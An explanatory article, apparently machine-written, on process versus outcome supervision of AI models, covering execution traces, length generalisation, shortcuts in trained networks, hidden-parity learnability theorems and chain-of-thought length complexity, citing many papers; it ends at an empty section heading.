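# Training AI models on intermediate steps: does it teach general algorithms, and must the algorithm be known first?

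## What it means to supervise steps or answers

Outcome supervision trains a model by comparing only its final answer with a target, or by rewarding only that answer. Process supervision also compares or rewards the intermediate steps that lead from the question to the answer. The distinction applies both to small networks that learn to sort lists and to large language models that solve mathematics problems.

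Advocates of process supervision claim that it pushes a model toward a general algorithm, a fixed procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input of any size. They argue that training on answers alone often produces a shortcut, a computation that gives right answers on inputs like those in training but not on all valid ones. The usual test is whether the model stays correct on inputs longer than any in training, which is called length generalisation.

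The main objection is that someone has to supply the steps, which seems to require already knowing the algorithm. The model must also write out its reasoning every time it answers, which takes time and computation.

### Learning from a loss, one token at a time

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this error, called the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent because the gradient of the loss points in the direction of steepest increase and the program moves the weights the opposite way. After many thousands of updates, the loss is usually low on the training examples. The network may still do poorly on other inputs, because gradient descent only reduces the loss on the examples used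 in training.

A language model is a network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word, part of a word, or a digit. To produce text, it picks a token, appends it, and runs again on the lengthened text. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* using a next-token generator $f$, which maps any string of tokens to one further token. Starting from a question $x$, the model applies $f$ to the text so far and appends the result, $T$ times in total. The last of the $T$ new tokens is the answer, and the tokens before it are intermediate "thinking", commonly called chain of thought. The same $f$, with the same weights, produces every one of them.

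### One sum, two losses

Take 372 + 158. The outcome target is 530. An execution trace is the sequence of intermediate states that an algorithm passes through on one input, and for the schoolbook method, working from right to left, it looks like this:

- 2 + 8 = 10, write 0, carry 1
- 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1
- 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, write 5

Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer 530, and $z_1, z_2, z_3$ the three lines of the trace. Write $p_\theta$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a piece of text. The answer loss is

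$$L_{\text{answer}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

It is zero when the model gives 530 a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Process supervision of the trace adds one term for each step, here with $T = 3$:

$$L_{\text{answer+steps}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_T) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

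Training averages either quantity over all the examples.

Suppose a model tends to omit carries. It might assign a probability of 0.9 to each of the correct first and third lines, 0.2 to the correct second line, and 0.95 to the correct answer given those lines. Using natural logarithms, the four loss terms are about 0.11, 1.61, 0.11 and 0.05. The second line accounts for 86% of the total, so most of the training signal comes from the step the model gets wrong.

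In addition, a wrong digit in the answer still hints at where the mistake lies, because each digit reflects one column. If the question were instead whether 372 + 158 is divisible by 3, the outcome target would be a single "no", and a wrong "yes" would give no hint that the mistake was a missed carry.

The answer loss also doesn't depend on how the model reaches the answer. A model could add the columns, count up from 372 in ones, or have memorised this sum, and in each case the loss on this example could be zero. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (Numeroso, 2024) likewise notes that every sorting algorithm turns a given list into the same sorted list, so inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish one algorithm from another. Numeroso's loss has the two parts shown above, an answer term and a sum over steps. It comes from neural algorithmic reasoning, where researchers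 train neural networks to execute known algorithms and call each supervised intermediate state a "hint".

The second formula conditions each step on the *correct* earlier steps, not on the steps the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing. While the model learns the second line of the sum, its input always includes the correct "carry 1" from the line above, even if the model would have written "carry 0". At test time, the model receives only the question and continues from its own earlier steps, which is called a rollout, so one wrong carry can make all the lines below it wrong.

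Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that the chance of a wrong final answer in a rollout is at most the sum of the model's error rates under teacher forcing on each step and on the answer. With a 1% error rate on each of the three lines and on the answer, the rollout fails at most 4% of the time. The bound is weaker for long traces, and reaches 100% at a hundred steps with 1% error each. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, estimates that at 99% accuracy per step, the probability that all hundred steps are correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

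### Four arrangements that look alike

Four ways of training are easy to confuse, partly because the model writes out steps in three of them.

| Arrangement | What training uses for 372 + 158 | Kind of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | The question, with 530 as the target; no steps appear | Outcome |
| Own steps, rewarded answer | The model writes steps of its own; it earns a reward if the last line is 530 | Outcome |
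| Imitated trace | The three column sums and 530, all as targets | Process (trace supervision) |
| Scored steps | The model writes steps of its own; each one receives a verdict | Process (step scoring) |

Theorists call training on only questions and answers end-to-end supervision. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares it to learning mathematics from a master who shows only finished proofs, and not the false starts and abandoned approaches behind them. The analogy slightly overstates what execution traces contain, since a trace of column addition has no false starts. The paper studies training with and without the steps, and in both cases the model is tested on a new question and must produce the answer without being given the steps.

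**Own steps, rewarded answer.** The model generates its own chain of thought and answer, with no target text to copy, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded outputs more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an outcome reward that is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. It says such rewards are common in mathematics and coding, where automatic checkers make them easy to compute.

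Since the reward does not depend on the steps, a run that contains the false line "7 + 5 = 13" but ends with the correct answer, 530, earns full marks. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give a real example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Asked how many face masks someone uses in two days, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues warn that a method is not process-based just because the model writes out its reasoning.

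One variant is even harder to place. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem from a model, discarded those with a wrong final answer, and trained the model to imitate the rest. The loss contains step terms, like the second formula above, but the model wrote the steps itself, and they became targets only because they led to correct final answers. By the paper's count, humans supply 1 to 4 tokens of labels per question, against hundreds when the model imitates a solution written by a person. Uesato and colleagues classify the method as outcome-based. This seems right, because the classification should depend on where the judgement about the steps comes from, and the form of the loss can be misleading.

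**Imitated trace.** Trace supervision trains the model to reproduce the steps of a given procedure. A program that runs the algorithm can generate the traces, or people can write them. The method penalises any departure from the procedure, even a correct one. If the target is the column method, a model that adds 372 and 158 from the left, with 300 + 100 = 400, 70 + 50 = 120, 2 + 8 = 10 and then 400 + 120 + 10 = 530, has a high loss even though every step is correct.

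**Scored steps.** Step scoring judges the steps the model produces without prescribing them, so the left-to-right solution passes. The reward becomes a sum of step rewards, $\sum_t r_t$, where each $r_t$ depends on the question and the steps so far. The scores can come from people, a formal checker, or a process reward model, which is a second model trained to score individual steps.

Papers use different rules to label a step as correct (1) or incorrect (0). For example, a model adding 372 and 158 might write "2 + 8 = 10, write 0, carry 1", then "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1", then "3 + 1 + 1 = 5", and answer 520. The second step leaves out the carried 1. Emadi labels each step by its own validity, which gives 1, 0, 1, because the third step is sound even though it follows a mistake. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake and marked everything from there on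 as incorrect. This gives 1, 0, 0, because steps get credit only while the solution could still lead to the right answer.

The field's terms do not exactly match these four arrangements. Emadi uses "process supervision" to mean only step scoring. In Emadi's "outcome supervision", the learner still sees every intermediate step, but the steps are not labeled as correct or incorrect. Emadi also describes a middle setting, in which every $k$-th step is labeled. In the work of Joshi and colleagues, however, a learner trained on answers sees no intermediate steps, and the alternative, "chain-of-thought supervision", is trace supervision.

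Papers can also measure success differently. Joshi and colleagues count only errors in the final answer, while *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) counts any wrong token in the chain as a failure. A result about one of these settings may therefore not hold in another with a similar name.

### Where the idea comes from

Teaching through intermediate goals is older than neural networks; Wies and colleagues trace it to the shaping of animal behaviour. In *Knowledge Matters* (2016), an influential early test with neural networks, Gülçehre and Bengio generated small black-and-white images of three shapes and trained models to tell whether all three were the same. The off-the-shelf methods they tried did no better than chance when trained only on yes-or-no labels. A network first trained on intermediate targets, which specified the shape at each location, solved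 the task easily.

Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, later solved the same task from the yes-or-no labels with a much smaller network and newer training techniques. Even a copy of the original network made some progress when they trained it for long enough. So the apparent need for intermediate targets was at least partly due to the limits of training methods at the time.

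Those targets were labels for parts of an image. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) introduced execution traces as targets. Its network learned addition from records of single moves on a scratch pad, such as writing a digit, marking a carry, or shifting one column left. It trained on sums of up to 20 digits and stayed correct at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to language models. They wrote the steps of long addition as ordinary text, placed them before the answer, and trained the model to produce both. They called the space for these steps the scratchpad, and the trace of 372 + 158 above is a wordier version of their format. Models trained without a scratchpad on sums of up to eight digits failed completely on nine and ten digits. With a scratchpad, larger models were more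 accurate on those longer sums.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems, in what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison on a natural-language task. Before any reward model was added, models trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, and models trained on final answers alone got 23.5% wrong. The methods differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 11.4% contained a faulty step after imitation and 19.8% after training on final answers. These faulty-step rates are noisy. Each varies with whether one annotator or both had to find the mistake, and the resulting ranges overlap widely.

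## How a general algorithm differs from a shortcut

Write $X$ for the set of all valid inputs to a task, $f^*(x)$ for the correct answer to $x$, and $D$ for the distribution that the training examples come from. A procedure $g$ is a general algorithm if

$$g(x) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

A procedure $g$ is a shortcut if it is almost always right on inputs drawn from $D$ but $g(x) \neq f^*(x)$ for some valid $x$. The definitions of a general algorithm and a shortcut concern only answers, so column addition and counting up in ones are both general algorithms for addition, although counting is far slower.

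Language models use a shortcut for addition. They usually write a sum from left to right, so they have to produce the leading digit before working through the carries from the right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that they do this by looking one column ahead. In 372 + 158, the hundreds add to 4 and the tens add to 12, which carries a 1, so the first digit is 5. If the second number is 128 instead, the tens add to 9, and whether they carry depends on the units, which the shortcut ignores. The correct answer is 500, but a model that assumes no carry starts with a 4.

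### Why researchers test on longer inputs

A rule that never carries from a column whose digits add up to 9 gets about 9% of random three-digit sums wrong, and about 60% of random twenty-digit sums, because a longer sum has more columns where the rule can fail. Longer inputs expose many shortcuts, since patterns that are rare in short inputs become common in long ones. Testing a model on longer sums is also easy, because a program can generate any number of them with their answers, and the model is very unlikely to have memorised them. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) calls this a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying pattern, and adds that it matters in practice because long training examples are scarce and take a lot of compute to train on.

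The test is not conclusive either way. A model with a sound procedure for adding columns might fail because it can't reliably represent the twenty-first column, and a model that passes at 100 digits might still fail at 101.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave this second worry its best-known form in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different operation, "quus":

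$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as plus. These sums also fit a rule with the cut-off at 58 or any larger number, so infinitely many rules agree with them. Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant addition, though he does not doubt arithmetic itself.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. Sums of up to 20 digits are consistent with both addition and a rule that returns 0 for anything longer, and testing up to 100 digits only moves the possible cut-off to 101 digits. They conclude that no score on a finite benchmark establishes that a model has acquired a rule, even when the benchmark goes beyond the training range.

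Two procedures can also write the same traces on short inputs but differ on longer ones. Suppose a procedure adds columns from right to left but drops every carry from the sixtieth column on. It writes exactly the same steps as the schoolbook method on all sums of up to fifty digits.

Barman and colleagues go further and say we should not expect models to learn rule-following from finite use. This doesn't follow from the argument alone, because addition is one of the rules that fit the examples, and nothing in the argument makes the wrong ones more likely. Reed and de Freitas's network, for instance, stayed correct on sums far longer than any in its training.

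Examples can't identify the correct rule unless the learner has some preference among rules, but with the right preference, finite data can be enough. Chen and colleagues study a learner that always returns the simplest rule consistent with its data. If the true rule is a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of $n$ states, then labelled examples of all strings up to length $2n - 2$ are enough to identify it. Parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, needs two states, so examples of all strings of up to two symbols are enough to identify the rule for strings of every length. The learner also eventually finds the right rule for context-free grammars, which can describe things like nested brackets, but no computable formula gives the required length of the examples from the size of the grammar.

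Barman and colleagues object that appeals to eventual learning assume a term keeps one meaning as inputs grow, which the sceptic disputes. This objection matters for a theory of meaning, but it matters less for training a network to add, because a program fixes the correct answers in advance. The open question there is whether training finds a rule that matches those answers.

Another objection is that people face the same underdetermination, since Kripke's example was about a person. Kripke answered that an extension of a rule is correct if it survives correction by a community. Barman and colleagues reply that this helps speakers more than models, because other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model at test time is checked only against judgements already made about a fixed set of cases. They add that shared practice determines which answer counts as correct but doesn't explain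 what ability produces it.

The contrast with the frozen benchmark is weaker for a model still in training, because an automatic checker can keep correcting it on new sums. The point about ability seems stronger. Children and networks both see a finite number of sums, so if children extend column addition to new sums more reliably, the reason must be what they bring to the examples or how they are taught.

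### Addition beyond the training range

Barman and colleagues trained each of several pretrained models on 50,000 random sums of numbers with up to $n$ digits. They then tested each model on 2,000 sums per range and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

| Model and largest training length | Method | Up to $n$ digits | $n+1$ or $n+2$ | $n+3$ or $n+4$ |
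|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, $n=6$ | Plain text | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small, $n=6$ | Column decoder | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, $n=20$ | Plain text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, $n=20$ | Number features | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, $n=20$ | Abacus | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, $n=30$ | Plain text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B, $n=30$ | Number features | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

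The column decoder receives the digits in aligned columns and writes the answer starting with the units digit. The number-features method adds a numerical code to the text of each number. Abacus labels each digit with its column, which helps the model line up units with units and tens with tens.

The drop in accuracy for plain text is too steep to come from occasional errors. If Qwen3-0.6B's errors within its training range were random and equally likely at every digit, it would still get more than half of the 21- and 22-digit sums right, but it got none right.

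Of the two aids for Qwen3-0.6B, number features are a mild form of process supervision, because they come with extra training targets that include the pattern of carries. Abacus gives no information about carries, yet it did over three times as well at 23 and 24 digits. Information about which digits belong together apparently helped more at those lengths than training to predict the carries.

Abacus can do better than 34%. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, also trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and got good accuracy at 100 digits. They used a different training set-up, so the 34% probably has more to do with how Barman and colleagues adapted their pretrained model than with Abacus itself.

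In another test, Barman and colleagues put a recursive rule for column addition in the prompt and asked models to write out every intermediate state. They did not train the models on the rule, and they turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning mode. At five digits, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it wrote a correct sequence of states for only 24 of those. For 55900 + 40560, it filled its running result with zeros, reached a final state that would return 100000, and then gave the correct answer, 96460. So even when a model writes out steps and answers correctly, the answer may come from some other computation.

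### Shortcuts inside trained networks

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by examining a network's internal activity. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama3-8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the answer probabilities changed. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of 16 layers were enough to produce correct answers.

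Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Each has a small effect, and together they favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the neurons to patterns of this kind and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually during training, without the abrupt late switch to a general solution that researchers call grokking.

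An important limit of this evidence is that Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to add in columns. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with one-digit tokens might work differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites studies that found column sums and carries inside networks, including a two-layer network that learned the whole carry procedure.

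Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers track the state of a finite automaton. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, process all positions of an input in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. An input of 100 symbols takes the automaton through 100 state changes, but a transformer may have only a few layers. Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut, even if it is correct on every input, which differs from the definition above. They proved that such solutions exist for every finite automaton. In their experiments, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each of 19 automata.

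Some of these solutions are also shortcuts in the sense that they fail on some valid inputs. For parity, the networks seem to count the 1s and look up whether the count is odd, which works only for counts that occurred often enough in training. A random string of 100 binary symbols nearly always has between 35 and 65 1s. Accuracy fell on strings with unusual counts and on strings longer than those in training.

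In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) provide an even closer match to plus and quus. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct numbers, changing only the random starting weights. All the networks sorted the training lists perfectly, but they had learned two different solutions. Some relied on both attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between positions, and sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. The others used only one attention layer and failed on longer lists.

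The one-layer solution also fails on some lists of 16 numbers, such as 40 to 55 in shuffled order. Random training lists almost never contain so many numbers this close in value, so these failures barely affected the training loss. Numbers close in value are common in longer lists drawn from the same range.

At the default settings, 26% of networks found the two-layer solution. Raising the scale of the second layer's starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013 increased this to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. A general preference for simple solutions would not reliably help, either. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solution did better on longer lists. It did worse on some lists with duplicates, so a solution that does well on longer inputs can still be weak in other ways.

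### How far traces narrow the choice

Traces do rule out many wrong rules. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how well they separate the true procedure $h^*$ from a rival $h$ by

$$I(h^*, h) = -\log \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[h \text{ and } h^* \text{ give the same steps and answer on } x\big].$$

The larger this quantity is, the fewer examples it takes to tell the two apart. Suppose there are a million candidate rules, and every rule that gets more than 1% of answers wrong produces a different trace on at least half of all inputs. About 1,700 examples with answers alone, or about 25 with traces, are enough to rule out all the bad rules with 95% confidence. The advantage disappears if the steps are unrelated to the answers.

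However, this guarantee only covers inputs from the training distribution. The adder that drops carries from the sixtieth column onward still gets every answer and step right on sums of up to fifty digits, so no number of traces of such sums can rule it out.

Barman and colleagues tested the effect of traces on a simpler task. A small transformer was given a sequence of positive and negative integers and had to output, for each position, whether all the numbers so far were positive. The training sequences had up to 40 numbers and the test sequences up to 100. Under direct supervision, the model was trained to output only the true-or-false values. Under trace supervision, it first output a line for each number containing the previous true-or-false value, the number and the new value. Accuracy collapsed beyond the training range under both methods, but at longer lengths with traces.

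However, the true-or-false values are themselves the intermediate states of the scanning procedure, so both versions supervise the states, and this is not quite a comparison of answers with steps. The trace adds a copy of each number next to the state it updates, which lets the model work out the next state from a few neighbouring tokens. Traces also make the text much longer, at roughly 365 tokens for 40 numbers and 905 for 100, so part of the remaining collapse may come from positions the model never encountered in training.

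The automata experiments support the same conclusion. In their standard training, Liu and colleagues gave the correct state after every symbol as a target, and the networks still learned parallel solutions. Supervising every state did not force the network to compute each one from the one before. They then had the model write the states one at a time, with attention biased toward recent tokens. It learned the step-by-step solution and stayed perfectly accurate on the longer strings they tested. The attention bias was a change to the architecture, so this result can't be attributed to the written steps alone.

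Traces narrow the set of rules that fit the training data, but the architecture, the starting weights and other built-in preferences help determine which of the remaining rules the model learns. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) study an idealised learner that fits every input up to half of some maximum length while keeping a penalty on complexity as low as possible. They prove that, for a certain class of functions, this learner is correct up to the full length once the training inputs are long enough. The class includes deciding which of two symbols is more common in a string. The proof gives no guarantee for adding $n$-digit numbers, which is outside the class, at least for transformers with standard position labels or none.

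A different model design can change the outcome. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports that tiny transformers with a specially designed parameterisation achieved perfect length generalisation from random starting weights.

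## Why steps can make an unlearnable task learnable

For some tasks, training fails to find the rule even when a few hundred example answers would be enough to identify it. Theorists often illustrate this with hidden-subset parity. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits. The answer depends on a hidden set of half the positions, which is the same for every string. It is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has to predict the answer for new strings.

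With 128 bits, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ possible subsets of 64 positions. A wrong subset gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 150 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is less than one in 50 million. The examples are therefore enough to identify the right subset, but no computer could check $10^{37}$ subsets one at a time. Nor can a search work by getting gradually closer, because a guess with 63 of the 64 positions right is still correct on only half of all inputs.

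### A tree of small steps

Wies and colleagues split the problem into steps that each combine two bits. Take 8 bits, with secret positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the input 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1. The steps form a small tree, with two pairs at the bottom and the answer at the top:

- Bottom left: positions 2 and 3 contain 0 and 1, an odd number of 1s, so write 1
- Bottom right: positions 5 and 8 contain 0 and 1, so write 1
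- Top: the two bits just written are 1 and 1, an even number of 1s, so the answer is 0

The training text is the input followed by 1, 1, 0. It doesn't show which positions each new bit came from, so the model still has to learn them.

For 128 bits, the tree has 32 pairs at the bottom, followed by levels of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which makes 63 steps including the answer. The first step has 8,128 candidate pairs. Later steps can also use the bits already written, but the number of candidate pairs grows to only 17,955 by the last step. Trying every pair at every step means checking about 800,000 pairs in total.

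### The theorem and its assumptions

Wies and colleagues analysed a simple recurrent network, which reads one bit at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. Training adjusts only the weights that update this memory and leaves the others at their random starting values. The network is trained with teacher forcing, and the loss covers both the steps and the answer.

The main assumption is that the network can compute each new bit by taking a weighted sum of a few earlier bits ($N$ of them), applying a low-degree polynomial, and checking whether the result is positive. For a pair of bits with sum $s$, the polynomial $2(s-1)^2 - 1$ works, because it equals 1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ. The paper's measure of difficulty, $\phi$, grows polynomially with the length of the sequence but exponentially with $N$ and with the degree of the polynomial. In the tree,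 $N$ and the degree are both 2, however long the input is. Without the steps, the answer depends on $N = d/2$ bits at once, so $\phi$ is exponential in $d$.

The theorem states that a wide enough network reaches an average final-answer error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of updates of order

$$\left(\frac{\phi + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

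ignoring logarithmic factors. The required width is also polynomial. This is the error in a rollout, even though the network trained with teacher forcing.

The proof closes this gap with the bound from the first section, that the chance of a wrong answer in a rollout is at most the sum of the steps' error rates under teacher forcing. Suppose that, on some input, the network would get every step right if it were given the correct earlier steps. In a rollout it then writes the correct first step, so it has the correct input for the second step, and so on to the answer. A wrong answer therefore requires at least one error under teacher forcing on the same input, and the probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. With 63 steps, an average error rate of about 0.016% per step keeps the final error to at most about 1%.

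Wies and colleagues then extended the result to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. For inputs of a fixed length, a circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and the output of each gate can serve as one step. But this doesn't show that the network learns a general algorithm, because each circuit is built for one input length, so a guarantee for 128-bit inputs doesn't cover 129-bit inputs.

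They also tested parity on transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, with inputs of 8 to 256 bits. At 32 bits, the model learned the task easily when trained with intermediate steps, but learned nothing from answers alone in over 2 million updates. An ordinary program could check every candidate subset at that size, since there are only about 600 million.

### One gradient update for a transformer

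Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer learns any hidden parity in a single gradient update when the loss includes the intermediate parities and training uses teacher forcing.

This is possible because the model only has to learn which two earlier bits to average for each new bit. To write a new bit, the model takes a weighted average of the earlier bits, coded as +1 and −1, and applies a fixed function that returns 1 if the average is 1 or −1, and −1 if the average is 0. If the model splits all its weight equally between two bits, the output is their parity.

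If the weight starts out evenly spread, one large update can move nearly all of it onto the correct two positions. Near zero, the fixed function behaves like a constant plus a multiple of the square of the average, and that square contains the product of every pair of bits. Only the product of the correct pair is correlated with the target, so the gradient shifts weight towards those two positions.

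Kim and Suzuki also removed teacher forcing, so the model had to train on steps it generated itself. It still learned parity in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically, but it needed extra data to check its earlier steps and a filter that blocked uninformative ones. In both cases, the model already contains the operation that each step needs. Most models would have to learn that operation too, so the single update shows how much information the steps provide, but isn't a realistic estimate of training time.

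### Parity is easy for other methods

Gradient descent struggles without the steps because it learns from the average loss over many examples. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so this average contains almost no information about which subset is the secret one. The differences between subsets shrink exponentially with $d$, so tiny errors in the gradients can hide them. Kim and Suzuki extended an earlier proof of this to finite training sets. They also corrected the version by Wies and colleagues, which holds only when an adversary chooses the errors, not for every small error.

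A different method solves the problem quickly. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is in the secret subset and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives a linear equation,

$$s_1 x_1 + s_2 x_2 + \dots + s_d x_d = y \pmod 2,$$

and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve simultaneous equations, finds the subset from a number of examples proportional to $d$ and about $d^3$ operations. For 128 bits, that is about 2 million operations. It relies on the answers containing no mistakes, since even one wrong equation can spoil the solution.

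Wies and colleagues note that the proof doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, a form of gradient training that updates on a few examples at a time, and that others have shown this method can learn parity from a specially constructed starting point. The transformers that Wies and colleagues trained at 32 bits had no such starting point. Parity therefore shows that intermediate steps can make ordinary network training succeed where it would otherwise fail, but it doesn't show that every learner needs them.

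### Tasks that no efficient learner can learn from answers

To cover every polynomial-time learner, Wies and colleagues use pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers believe exist. These functions are quick to compute with a secret key, but their outputs look random to any efficient observer without it. A polynomial-time learner that could predict such a function from questions and answers alone would break the cryptography. If the learner could also see the output of every gate in the computation, it could learn the function one gate at a time.

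The same argument applies to reinforcement learning on final answers. A program that has the question-answer pairs can calculate the rewards itself, so they add no information about the function. Reinforcement learning can still work on easier tasks, or when earlier training has taught the model something useful.

Joshi and colleagues prove a similar gap for a very simple next-token rule. Each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits reaches a threshold. With the steps visible, finding suitable weights is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. With answers alone, no polynomial-time learner can do better than chance by any fixed margin, assuming that small circuits of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers are hard to learn. Any one of the following would imply this assumption:

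- Inverting the RSA encryption function, recognising quadratic residues (squares in modular arithmetic), or factoring certain products of two primes is hard.
- The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, another standard assumption in cryptography, holds.
- Finding the unique shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, is hard.
- Proving that random K-SAT formulas have no solution is hard, where K-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of constraints on K variables each.
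- Local pseudorandom generators exist. These stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits.

Wies and colleagues rely on either pseudorandom functions or the random K-SAT assumption.

In October 2026, AI systems refuted another famous hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent to a multiple of $n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$, apart from a polynomial factor in the running time. This is smaller than $cn$ for any constant $c > 0$ when $n$ is large enough.

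Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm that beats the exponential bound.

Neither bound is polynomial, and the learning results assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the relevant problem. The refutation therefore does not contradict these assumptions, including the one about random K-SAT, though they remain unproven. It also has no immediate practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and constraints.

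### How many steps a task needs

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) introduced length complexity, the smallest number of tokens a given type of model must write, up to and including the answer, to compute every function in some class. A more powerful next-token rule can reduce this number, but each step may then be harder to learn. For parity, for example, the chain gets shorter if each step combines more bits. The table applies this to a secret subset of 64 out of 128 positions.

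| Bits combined in each step | Steps, including the answer | Candidates for the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 8,128 |
| 4 | 21 | 10.7 million |
| 8 | 9 | 1.4 trillion |
| 64 | 1 | $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ |

In general, combining $k$ bits at a time reduces the number of steps by a factor of about $k$, but the resources gradient-based learners need grow exponentially with $k$.

A different procedure avoids much of this trade-off. Malach shows that parity needs only about $\log n$ tokens if each token comes from a weighted sum and a threshold. The model can write the number of 1s in the secret positions in binary, starting with the highest place value. If 37 of the 64 positions contain a 1, the model checks whether the count is at least 64 (no), then 32 (yes, leaving 5). It compares the remainder with 16 (no), 8 (no), 4 (yes, leaving 1), 2 (no) and 1 (yes). Each check produces one binary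 digit, and the last digit is the parity, so seven tokens are enough.

Each of these steps depends on all 64 secret bits, but it's still easy to learn, because a good guess at the weights gets partial credit. So depending on only a few bits is enough to make a step learnable, but it isn't required. The learner must be able to find each step, and whether it can depends on the procedure someone chooses to write down.

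Malach proved that even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any efficiently computable function when trained on the right dataset with steps like these. In an experiment, a small network with no attention layers learned to multiply four-digit numbers by training on fully written-out calculations. It got 96.9% of 1,000 unseen problems exactly right, matching a reported result for a fine-tuned transformer with about nine times as many parameters. The test problems also used only four-digit numbers, so the experiment doesn't test length generalisation.

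### How many examples a learner needs

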